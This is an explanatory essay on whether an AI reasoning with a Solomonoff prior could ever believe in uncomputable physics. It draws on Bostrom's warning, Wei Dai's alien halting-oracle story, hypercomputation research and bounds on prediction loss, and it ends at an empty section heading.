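# Can an AI with a Solomonoff prior believe in uncomputable physics?

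## Bostrom's warning about an AI that rules out an uncomputable universe

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. The Solomonoff prior is the best-known prior in the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence, and it includes only hypotheses that a computer program can carry out. It therefore gives zero probability to a universe whose laws no program can reproduce, and a reasoner that starts from it can never come to believe in such a universe, no matter what evidence it sees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of this in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014). Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had raised the same problem in 2005 with a story about aliens who sell boxes that solve the halting problem. How much this limitation matters depends on what a reasoner with this prior can believe, what it can predict, and how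 well it would do if it acted on the prior, which are easy to confuse.

In chapter 13, Bostrom lists choices facing anyone who builds a superintelligent AI: its goals, its decision theory, its epistemology, and whether people review its plans. Within a Bayesian framework, the epistemology is the prior. Bostrom worries about a prior that is good enough to make the AI effective in most matters but wrong about an important one. He likens such an AI to a quick-witted person with a false dogma who "tilts at windmills". A much worse prior might do less damage, because an AI that reasons badly enough will not be clever enough to be dangerous.

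One of Bostrom's examples is a prior that gives zero probability to an infinite universe. An AI with that prior would reject every cosmological theory that implied infinity, whatever the astronomical evidence, and might make foolish choices as a result. Another example is a prior that gives zero probability to "the universe not being Turing-computable". Bostrom remarks that many priors in the literature share this feature, and that the consequences are poorly understood if the universe is in fact uncomputable. He sees no obvious reason why an AI with such a prior could not still outcompete everyone else. He gives the computability warning only one sentence, however, and describes no case in which the false belief does harm.

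### What no program can compute

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding one of finitely many symbols, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and when it stops. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape, and ordinary programming languages can express the same computations. Something is computable if some Turing machine can work it out, with no limit on time or tape.

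Some well-defined questions have no computable answer. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Then a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H outputs about that run. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such H exists.

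Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because a program still running after a billion years might stop later. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program will stop. Hypercomputation is any physical process that computes what no Turing machine can. Such a process is at least mathematically coherent. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a "Zeno machine" that performs one operation in half a time unit, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so on. It completes infinitely many operations in one time unit, so it can run a program for infinitely many steps and report whether it ever stopped.

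The proof above also applies to programs that can consult a halting oracle. No such program can decide, for every program of the same kind, whether it halts. For every oracle, there is a harder problem that requires a stronger oracle.

### Two theses with one name

Bostrom calls the assumption built into these priors the "Church–Turing thesis", a name used for two different claims, only one of which is about the universe.

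The original thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing formulated independently in the 1930s, is that a Turing machine can calculate anything an idealised person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. An alien device that solved the halting problem through strange physics would not refute this thesis, because nobody would be following a mechanical procedure.

The assumption Bostrom means is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which claims that no physical process computes anything a Turing machine cannot. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives the physicist David Deutsch's version, in which a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which every physical aspect of every real system is computable, and a weaker one that covers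 only the functions that physical computing systems compute. Nobody knows which version, if any, is correct.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg makes the same distinction for theories of prediction. The original thesis limits only the methods a statistician can use, not nature. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that anyone who calls a prior over computable worlds truly universal is also committed to the claim that nature is computable, which is "hard to evaluate".

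The Solomonoff prior leaves out worlds whose probabilities no program can compute. Imagine a lamp that flashes in the nth second if and only if the nth program, in some fixed list of all programs, eventually stops. The law is easy to state in English, but no program can compute the full sequence of flashes. Chance alone does not make a world uncomputable in this sense. An endless series of fair coin tosses will almost certainly match no program's output, but a very short program can compute the *probabilities*, one half at every toss, and the prior includes such probabilistic hypotheses. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) similarly notes that Solomonoff induction can succeed in a world that is neither discrete nor deterministic.

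### Why a zero stays zero

Bayes' rule fixes how the probability of a hypothesis H changes when evidence E comes in:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

The old probability P(H) is a factor on the right-hand side. If it is zero, the product is zero, no matter how well H predicted the evidence.

A reasoner who instead starts with a probability of one in a billion for H can be persuaded by evidence. If each piece of evidence is twice as probable when H is true as when H is false, each piece doubles the odds on H. After ten pieces, the probability is about one in a million. After thirty, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.07 billion and H is slightly more likely than not, at 52 percent. After forty, the odds are about 1,100 to 1 in favour. The reasoner who started at zero stays at zero, however many pieces arrive.

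The calculations apply only if the evidence favours H. If a computable hypothesis predicts the same observations equally well, each piece of evidence leaves the odds between it and H unchanged. Such a hypothesis always exists, because for any finite record of observations there is a program that prints it. Only the program's length counts against the hypothesis, so the details of the Solomonoff prior matter here.

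### The Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed the prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin later gave it a rigorous form. Take a universal machine that reads a program bit by bit and prints a sequence of bits as it goes. Choose the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The Solomonoff prior M gives to a sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n), so

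M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that make the machine print x

where p counts only up to the bit at which x is complete, so that the sum includes nothing twice.

A toy machine with four programs shows how this works.

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 000000… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 010101… |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0, then nothing more |
| 111 | 1/8 | 111111… |

Three programs begin their output with 0, so M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Only one program prints 00, so M(00) = 1/2, and only one prints 01, so M(01) = 1/4. After a first 0, the probability of another 0 is M(00)/M(0) = 4/7, and the probability of a 1 is 2/7. These add up to only 6/7 because the remaining 1/7 belongs to the program that prints nothing after the first 0. Since the probabilities can sum to less than 1, mathematicians call M a semimeasure and not a probability measure. If the next bit is 1,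 only program 10 fits the data, and the reasoner predicts the rest of 010101… with certainty.

In the toy example, a sequence that starts 001 has probability zero, so a reasoner who saw it would have no hypothesis left. But a universal machine can run every program, so every finite sequence has a positive probability. Even in an uncomputable universe, a Solomonoff reasoner would therefore never observe something it had thought impossible, because some program would always fit the data so far.

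M can also be written as a weighted average of probabilistic laws. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves that drawing a random program is equivalent to drawing a law, with short descriptions favoured, and then letting that law generate the data. The laws in the average are those whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. The paper starts from the "minimal assumption that our world is computed". This is the assumption Bostrom warns about, although it is modest for most purposes.

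M is uncomputable. Finding M(x) requires knowing which programs will ever print x, and a program that has printed nothing for a million years may still do so. The best available method is to run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each as it prints x. The running total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far it still has to go. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals, so the estimate can rise or fall.

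An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that cleverer programming will not help. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at every step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. So no computable method can learn every computable sequence, as Sterkenburg sets out in detail. A program can approximate every hypothesis in M, but a reasoner who uses M would have to be something that M gives no weight to. This mismatch matters most for agents such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent.

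### Is any known physics uncomputable?

Physicists have found no process that computes anything a Turing machine cannot. Quantum computers probably solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer can solve the same problems given enough time.

The most serious candidate for uncomputable physics comes from general relativity. In some curved spacetimes, known as Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can travel along a path on which infinite time passes while an observer elsewhere waits only a finite time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. At the end of the wait, the observer can tell whether the program ever halts by whether a signal has arrived. These spacetimes include rotating black holes and anti-de Sitter space, a standard solution of Einstein's equations with a negative cosmological constant. The physical Church-Turing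 thesis therefore appears to fail in classical general relativity taken alone.

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects close the loophole. In anti-de Sitter space the computer has to accelerate, and an accelerating object experiences empty space as a warm bath of particles. A particle energetic enough to destroy the computer is unlikely to arrive in any finite stretch of time, but one will almost surely arrive if the computer runs forever. The problem with black holes is that they evaporate. Surrounding one with radiation at its own temperature could sustain it, but the computer outside would then sit in a warm bath again. In the cases they study, if the observer and computer can survive energies up to E, the speed-up is enormous but finite, at most a factor that grows exponentially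 with the product of E and the observer's waiting time.

Their argument has gaps. It covers only observers with bodies, and leaves out a mind transmitted as pure information at the speed of light. The black-hole case relies on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity. Borsten and Kim observe that each physical theory has its own physical Church-Turing thesis, which is true for some theories and false for others. We don't yet know the final theory of physics, so we don't know whether its thesis is true.

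Other results show that some questions about physical models are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. The most famous concerns the spectral gap, the energy difference between a material's lowest state and the next one up. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) constructed, for each whole number n, a model of particles on a flat grid that interact only with their neighbours. The nth model has a gap of at least 1 if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and no gap if the machine runs forever. A program that could find the gap from a description of the interactions would therefore solve the halting problem. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the result from grids to chains of particles.

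This does not give anyone a halting oracle, because the gap is a property of a grid that grows without limit. An ordinary computer can work out the energy levels of a grid of any fixed size, given enough time. As the grid grows, a model may look gapless and then suddenly develop a gap at a size that no program can compute in general. A laboratory sample could show at most the results of computations that fit inside it, and a computer could check those by running them. Cubitt and colleagues also call their models "highly artificial" and do not know whether the result still holds if the models are changed slightly.

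In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues nevertheless argue from undecidable questions to an uncomputable universe. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a list of axioms with mechanical rules of inference. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any such system that is consistent and can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They claim that some of these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed states of black holes, and conclude that nature is partly non-algorithmic and cannot be a simulation. If they are right, the Solomonoff prior does not include the true laws of physics.

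Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that Faizal and colleagues have confused what a system of rules can prove with what it can do. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. No program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, yet any laptop can compute the next step. A commenter in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) makes the same objection. To show that nature is uncomputable, one would need a process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question, and Faizal and colleagues do not identify one. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2026) is harsher and likens their appeal to non-algorithmic understanding to theology.

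In *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument…”* (2026), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues insist that their claim is about nature, not human minds, and cite the spectral gap in support. But they are answering a sympathetic letter and don't address Redden's objection, which seems decisive. A Game of Life universe would have many undecidable questions, yet the Solomonoff prior would include it because a short program can generate it.

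So the evidence favours a computable universe, without coming close to certainty. An AI that assigned zero prior probability to an uncomputable universe would be more certain than the logician Martin Davis, who spent years arguing against hypercomputation on the ground that the supposed examples drop finiteness conditions that Turing's analysis requires. Davis asked whether one could utterly exclude a physical realisation of an uncomputable quantity, and answered "Of course not" (quoted in *Martin Davis*, 2025).

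### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom does not think designers have to get the prior exactly right. He expects a wide range of priors to lead to much the same beliefs in the end, because enough evidence outweighs "moderate differences in prior expectations". Enough evidence can persuade the reasoner who started at one in a billion, but not the one who started at zero. Bostrom allows for this by saying that designers must avoid a prior so extreme that the AI cannot learn vital truths even from plenty of experience. In the notes and the surrounding text, he mentions four ways they might do this.

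The most concrete is a mixture of diverse priors, which he suggests in note 45 to chapter 13. Let Q be a prior like Solomonoff's, except that its programs may consult a halting oracle. An AI could put all but a billionth of its weight on M and the last billionth on Q. The law of the flashing lamp would then start with a small positive probability, and evidence could raise it. A mixture gives a hypothesis zero probability only if every prior in it does, so mixing a hundred priors that all assume computability would not help. Q still leaves out worlds that need a stronger oracle, and Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal arguments against a universal predictor recur at each higher level. A mixture will therefore still rule out some worlds, but it may be good enough if the designers include the possibilities they take seriously.

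Bostrom also proposes giving the AI the fundamental principles that govern our own thinking. People can entertain an uncomputable universe, and physicists write papers about whether black holes would allow one, so an AI that reasoned as they do would not start by assigning it zero probability. The difficulty is writing those principles down. Human physicists treat the computability of nature as a conjecture they can revise, whereas a Solomonoff reasoner has it built into the definition of a hypothesis. A designer who chose M as a formal version of human reasoning would have turned the conjecture into a fundamental principle, perhaps without noticing.

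A designer could instead specify the prior indirectly, for example as the one we would choose after long reflection. The AI would use an interim prior while it worked out what we would choose. This could still work if the interim prior gave uncomputable universes zero probability, because a Solomonoff reasoner can investigate which prior humans would endorse just as it would any other question about humans. But the AI would have to switch to that prior automatically. If it treated the switch as a decision, it would expect some loss and no benefit from preparing for worlds that it is certain do not exist. Bostrom makes a parallel point about decision theory, which is that an AI that starts with a sufficiently wrong one may see no reason to change it.

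The last proposal, in note 19 to chapter 12, concerns the class of possible worlds that an AI considers. Bostrom observes that nineteenth-century scientists drawing up such a class would probably have left out curved spacetime and the many-worlds version of quantum theory, and that we are presumably making similar omissions. But if the class is too large, it becomes technically hard to spread probability over it. Ideally, he writes, the AI would have an open-ended ontology, which it could extend by the principles that we would use to decide whether to recognise a new kind of possibility. He does not say how to build one, and Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list. It is also unclear what would prompt the AI to extend the list. Scientists usually look for a new kind of theory when the old kind stops fitting, but for a Solomonoff reasoner some program always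 fits. The AI would need a subtler prompt, such as finding that the programs it needs keep getting longer while a one-sentence description in English, which it cannot treat as a hypothesis, remains right.

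## A box that claims to solve the halting problem

Wei Dai's story describes the kind of evidence that Bostrom's AI could never learn from. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines that an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and reports that some laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens sell black boxes that they say are halting oracles, each able to answer one question an hour. They provide a free sample, which nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing that contradicts the aliens' claim. Many people are ready to buy a box for their families, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its prior gives halting oracles zero probability, so it concludes that the sample has answered every question correctly by "pure chance".

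The AI in the story runs on a scheme that Hal Finney (2005) had described three days earlier in *UD + ASSA*. The scheme combines the universal distribution, also called the Solomonoff prior M, with a rule about which observer one should expect to be. Only the prior matters here. Dai concludes that M does not fully capture how people learn from experience, because people would eventually believe in the box. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, concedes that the story is an argument against adopting M as a foundation unless one is absolutely certain that halting oracles cannot exist. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, worried that somebody would program M into an AI and leave it "forever stuck" with the idea that uncomputable phenomena are impossible.

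### What tests could show

If the box answers "halts", the testers can confirm the answer by running the program until it stops. They can also use the box to estimate how long that would take. They ask about a modified program that halts only if the original stops within two steps, then within four, then eight, and so on until the box answers "halts". The wait may be longer than the age of the universe, in which case the testers can't confirm the answer.

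If the box answers "never halts", running the program can refute that answer but can't confirm it. Mathematicians can prove that some programs run forever, but no method of proof works for every program that does.

A box could therefore pass many tests without being an oracle. Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, asked how well anyone could test the box if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. An ordinary computer with the right algorithm could then solve many problems that look hopeless to us. A reply in the same thread suggested testing the box on random hard problems built around solutions the testers already know. Passing would show that the box can solve hard problems, but a computer with the fast algorithm would also pass.

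Some fake boxes are easier to catch. Suppose one outputs "halts" only if a formal system S contains a proof, shorter than some astronomical limit, that the program halts. A tester who can guess S and the limit can write a program that searches every proof in S below the limit for one showing that this very program halts. The program loops forever if it finds one and halts if it doesn't. If S proves only truths, the search finds no such proof, because finding one would make the program loop and the proof false. The program therefore halts and the fake box is wrong, which the tester knows without waiting for the search to finish. But a fake with a longer limit or a stronger system could answer that question correctly. Any finite series of tests fails to rule out some possible fakes.

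Quantum theory offers another kind of test, at least in principle. A checker questions two devices that share entangled particles but cannot communicate, and compares their answers. The theorem MIP* = RE shows how to turn any program into such a game. The devices can win almost every time if the program halts, but less than half the time if it does not, so a long run of wins is strong evidence that the program halts. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves the counterpart for programs that never halt, but it uses a more permissive mathematical model of entanglement, and nobody knows whether the extra strategies it allows are physically possible. Each game also tests only one program, so even a perfect record would not prove that the devices can handle every program.

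### A zero for the law but not for the answers

M gives zero probability to the law "this box answers every halting question correctly", but it gives positive probability to every finite sequence, including every finite record of the box's answers. A commenter on Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raises this as an objection to Dai's argument.

Whether this answers Dai depends on what the programs in M represent. Dai treats each program as a possible law of the universe, in which case the AI holds a false belief about the world that no evidence can correct. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky treats each program as a way of making predictions. He wrote in reply to Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, that M is meant to match any computable way of reasoning about the universe, including reasoning about uncomputable things, and "isn't trying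 to assume the universe is computable". If a physicist who comes to believe in the box is computable, some program in M makes the same predictions.

The AI would not necessarily come to share the physicist's belief. A program's weight in M depends on how well its output fits the observations. The AI could predict with great confidence that the physicist will call the box an oracle, and still give no weight to the hypothesis that the box is one.

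The AI could nevertheless make good use of the box. A commenter under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a strategy for predicting when programs will stop. If the aliens say that a program never halts, the strategy assigns zero probability to its stopping at each step. If they say that it halts, the strategy assigns a small positive probability at each step. It also mixes in a fallback strategy in case the aliens are wrong. This is computable because it takes the aliens' answers as data instead of working them out. M therefore includes the strategy, and the strategy's weight would grow as the answers held up.

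### How well M predicts the box

M can also predict the answers themselves surprisingly well. Suppose the scientists ask the box, in order, whether each program on a fixed computable list halts, and record 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts". If the box is genuine, no program can print the whole infinite sequence. But a short program can print the first n answers if it contains two numbers, n and k, where k is how many of the first n programs halt. It runs all n programs in parallel until k have halted. The rest never will, so it can then print every answer.

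For example, suppose exactly two of four programs halt. Program 3 stops after five steps and program 1 after nine thousand. Both halting programs have then been found, so programs 2 and 4 must run forever, and the answers are 1010.

Since k is at most n, it takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. This is the easy half of a result the mathematician Janis Barzdin published in 1968. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Li and Vitányi, states that, given n, the shortest program for the first n answers has at most log₂ n + c bits, where c does not depend on n. It also cites Barzdin's proof that the halting sequence needs at least log₂ n bits, so the upper bound can't be lowered much. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* notes that the bound rises to 2 log₂ n + c if the program has to describe n as well.

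If n = 2^20 (1,048,576), n is very easy to describe, so the program needs roughly 20 bits for k plus a constant. Predicting the answers by tossing a coin would take 1,048,576 bits, one for each answer.

The comparison carries over to M's predictions. Log loss, the usual penalty for a prediction, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a coin-tosser loses one bit per answer. M's total loss is at most the length of any program that prints the record. If the constant is as large as 1,000 bits, M loses at most about 1,020 bits over the million answers, or about a thousandth of a bit per answer. This is the loss of a forecaster who gives each correct answer a probability of 99.93 percent.

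M does this without being given k, because it contains a program for every possible value. If a program's value is too high, it waits forever for one more of the tested programs to halt and prints nothing. If the value is too low, it stops waiting too early and labels some slow programs "never halts", so it imitates the box only until the scientists reach one of those slow programs. Even the program with the correct k is only an imitation, since k gives no information about programs beyond the nth.

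The bound grows by about one bit each time the list doubles in length, so M gives at least roughly even odds, averaged over many doublings, that the box will make no mistakes in the next doubling. Someone who believed in the oracle would be almost certain of this. As the doublings continue without end, M's probability of a perfect record shrinks to zero, and Dai objects to this limit.

At one question an hour, a million answers would take about 114 years, and real scientists would not ask their questions in the order of a list. But the same trick works for questions in any order. There are about 2^1000 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so the number that halt can be written in about 1,000 bits, and that number is enough to work out which ones halt. If the constant is again 1,000 bits, M overtakes the coin-tosser within 2,000 questions, or less than three months. This would probably happen much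 sooner, because many halting questions are easy.

An AI using M would therefore expect the box to keep giving correct answers for a long time, as though the box were an ordinary computer with some enormous but finite limit. Dai is right that the AI could never accept the aliens' explanation, but wrong that it would attribute the answers to "pure chance".

Only an ideal reasoner that can use M can make these predictions. The short program has to wait for the slowest of the n programs to stop, and no computable function of n bounds that wait. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) describes the lower bound in Barzdin's result. For some lists of halting questions, any program that must finish within a computable time limit needs a number of bits proportional to n, whatever the limit. An AI that approximated M under such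 a limit could still answer the easy questions, but on these lists it would lose most of the saving.

### Chaitin's constant

M could not distinguish another alien product, a string of binary digits, from random ones. A commenter on *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a forum post that retells Dai's story, replaces the box with a sheet of paper that has a thousand-digit binary number on it. The aliens say the number is the beginning of Chaitin's constant, Ω, which is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses eventually halts.

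The first n digits of Ω are enough to solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. We run all programs in parallel and, whenever one stops, add 2^(−its length) to a running total. We wait until the total reaches the number formed by the first n digits. If a program of n bits or fewer stopped after that, it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω, which is impossible. So every such program that is still running will run forever.

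The digits carry the same kind of information as the count k, with almost no redundancy. Li and Vitányi give a lower bound of n − log₂ n − 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, minus a constant, on the length of a program that prints the first n digits of Ω when given n. For a thousand digits, this is about 983 bits minus the constant, so the digits can hardly be compressed. The halting sequence spreads a thousand bits of information over about 2^1000 answers, most of which can be predicted from the rest.

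No computable predictor can beat a coin-tosser on the digits of Ω by more than a fixed number of bits, however many digits it sees, and neither can M. It would give each new digit a probability of about one half, just as it would if the aliens had tossed a coin. The scientists would find it hard to check the sheet themselves, because running programs could expose a number that was too small but never one that was too large.

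### Larger priors

One possible fix is to give the AI a larger prior, such as one whose programs can consult a halting oracle. Dai objects that the same problem recurs with stronger oracles, which this prior still rules out.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed a wider prior that does not need an oracle. It allows a program to change its earlier output, provided that each digit eventually stops changing. Such a program can produce the halting sequence by writing 0 for every program, running them all in parallel, and changing a program's 0 to 1 when that program halts. Each digit changes at most once, although nobody watching can tell which zeros are final.

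In the exchange with Dai, Abram Demski pointed to this prior as an alternative to M. Demski noted a drawback, which is that no program can approximate it to any desired precision, even with unlimited time, whereas a program can do so for M. A theorem prover could still approximate part of it by proving that some programs' output settles down. Schmidhuber's prior also gives zero probability to a device that could always tell whether a given digit of a program's output will stop changing, because no program of this kind could imitate that device.

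Dai had earlier tried to avoid working through a series of ever stronger computers by using set theory, in which mathematicians can define almost everything they study. This prior weights a hypothesis by its descriptions in a formal set theory. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the weight. With 20 symbols, a ten-symbol description adds about one part in ten trillion. Set theory can define a halting oracle, an oracle for programs that use that oracle, and much more, so all of these get positive weight.

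The drawback is that nobody may be able to work out what a description refers to. A commenter under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove. Dai would give the weight to whichever digit is correct, and compares our ignorance of which one it is to our inability to compute M. But there is a procedure that approaches the right value of M from below, while there is no agreed procedure for settling the continuum hypothesis, and some mathematicians doubt that it is either true or false.

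### The argument from Tarski

Even the set-theoretic prior gives zero probability to a device that can decide the truth of any statement in set theory. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, one could construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not true. The device therefore has no finite description in the language, and so has no weight in a prior built from such descriptions. Dai thinks that if aliens offered to sell us such a device, we would give their claim a small but positive probability.

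A commenter replies in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that zero may be the right answer, because the device is impossible. If it can answer every question about the universe and is part of the universe, one can ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question, and neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct. Dai responds that the device only has to judge sentences in a particular formal language, which cannot describe the device. Dai's response seems right. A halting oracle for ordinary programs leads to no contradiction because those programs cannot consult it, and the truth-telling device avoids contradiction in the same way.

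The commenter then offers a substitute that the language *can* describe, a device that reports which sentences hold in every set. Dai finds that the two devices would give different answers for the sentence "The axioms of set theory are false." In Dai's view, this sentence holds in every set, because a structure that satisfies the axioms is too big to be a set, but it is false in the universe of all sets. The commenter doubts that there is a single universe of all sets for Dai's device to report on. Whether Dai's device is well defined therefore depends on an unsettled question in the philosophy of mathematics.

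Another commenter would redefine "computable" to include whatever such a device outputs, if somebody built one. People could do this, but an AI that only updates M by Bayes' rule could not. The new definition would also exclude the outputs of some stronger device.

Dai asks for a method of induction that gives a positive probability to a truth-telling device for *any* formal language, or a principled reason for giving some such devices zero. A commenter replies that this demand conflicts with Tarski's theorem, because the definition of truth for any whole collection of languages lies outside that collection. Dai agrees that the difficulty is not specific to Solomonoff induction.

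### The argument from Berry's paradox

*Re: is induction unformalizable?* (Marchal, 2005) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who blamed the problem on using algorithms to formalise induction and saw no reason to think that induction could not be formalised in some other way. Dai's later argument is more general because it applies to any definable prior, whether or not its definition involves programs.

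The argument adapts a paradox about definitions. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the example "the least number that cannot be defined in less than 100 words", which seems to define that number in 12 words. Dai takes any prior P over the whole numbers and considers the smallest x for which P(x) is less than 1/3^^^3. Such an x must exist, because infinitely many probabilities cannot all be at least 1/3^^^3 and still add up to one. The carets stand for the arrows in Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes.

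The definition of x is short. A universal prior is supposed to give simple things a reasonable probability, so it should give x far more than 1/3^^^3. But by definition P gives x less than that, so P is not universal.

Several people deny that x is simple in the relevant sense. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, commenters point out that the definition of x contains the definition of P, which may be long. They add that if P is uncomputable, as M is, the definition gives no way to compute x and so doesn't count as a description under M. Dai accepts this as an account of M but thinks a correct theory of induction should count the definition as one. For all we know, some uncomputable process could find x and present it to us.

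Demski questioned the assumption that probability should depend only on the length of a description, and asked whether the argument could work without it. Dai replied with a version that uses only the idea that a universal prior should dominate its rivals. A prior P dominates another prior P′ if, for some fixed positive number c, P(x) is at least c × P′(x) for every x. P may give things less probability than P′, but never by more than a fixed factor.

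For any P, Dai constructs a P′ that P does not dominate. For each n, P′ assigns probability 1/3^n to the smallest x for which P(x) is less than 1/3^^^n. Everywhere else, P′ is a scaled-down copy of P, so that the probabilities sum to one. At n = 2, P gives x a probability of less than one in 7.6 trillion, while P′ gives it one ninth, a ratio of more than 847 billion. The ratio grows without limit as n increases, so no constant c can bound it, as dominance requires. A language slightly richer than the one that defines P can define P′, and applying the same construction to P′ produces a prior that P′ does not dominate.

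This version does not depend on how anyone measures simplicity, so the complaint about description length does not apply to it. Demski also suggested that x might be ill-defined. That may be true if x is meant to cover all definable priors at once, since no language can define truth for every language. But Dai replied that for any particular well-defined P, x is well defined in a language at most one level up. Demski agreed that this easily defeats any particular candidate, and suggested that a good theory might still "fall prey" to the argument if it could explain why that is acceptable.

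If so, M's failure to cover every possible device is not by itself a reason to reject M, because every alternative fails in the same way at some level. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* separately raises the practical question of whether an AI that approximated M would do as well as any other agent we might build, even without what we would consider correct beliefs.

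## Prediction contests in an uncomputable world

In a 2009 reply to Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that M doesn't need to include the true laws of the universe as long as no computable reasoner can predict much better than M does. Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat M at prediction, and that coming to believe in uncomputable physics would not seem to help.

The claim rests on a short proof. Suppose that a predictor P has weight w in the mixture. M(x) is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of them is w × P(x). So for every finite sequence x,

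M(x) ≥ w × P(x)

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) − log₂ w

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the second line. Its left-hand side is M's total log loss on x, because M's probability for x is the product of its probabilities for successive symbols, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. M's total loss therefore exceeds P's by at most −log₂ w. This holds for any x, whether a program, a coin or a halting oracle produced it.

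A rival with weight 2^(−100) can outscore M by at most 100 bits in total, however long the contest runs. Over a million predictions, that averages at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction. *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a forum post about an introductory text, says that the limit on a computable human's lead holds "even if the universe is uncomputable and loves the human".

Sterkenburg, who gives the proof for mixtures in general, compares the result to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. Sterkenburg warns that a stronger version of the claim is false, because M's predictions can fail to converge to the truth on a sequence where a rival's predictions do converge.

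The constant can also be large. If the shortest program that reasons like a particular mathematician had a trillion bits, the mathematician could gain one bit per second for more than 31,000 years without violating the bound. This is a worst case, because much shorter programs may predict nearly as well.

### Using an oracle without believing in it

The theorem also covers strategies that rely on the alien box's answers. M can use these strategies while giving zero probability to the box being an oracle. A strategy can even treat the answers as coin tosses when predicting the box itself, but rely on them when predicting anything else.

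In his 2008 blog post *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether programs halt. An observer could not tell just by looking that the light was right, and would have to be built with "faith in the light". M includes programs that assume the light is right and programs that assume it is wrong, and their weights depend on how well they predict.

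In a simple example, orb A displays the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, Ω, one at a time, and orb B repeats each digit before A shows the next. A predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability would lose two million bits on the first million digits from each orb. A program that does this for A but copies A's digit for B would lose only about one million. If this program has weight 2^(−50), M loses at most about 1,000,050 bits, although no program in M can generate Ω.

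M would come to expect the orbs to keep agreeing, because a program that treated their agreement as a coincidence would lose an extra bit on every pair of digits and would soon have almost no weight.

It is less clear whether a halting oracle would help M predict much else. M already includes a program for every computable process, so it doesn't need the oracle to predict how an ordinary computer will behave. The oracle helps most if something else in the world is also uncomputable and depends on the same information, as orb B does on orb A.

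### Predicting part of a sequence

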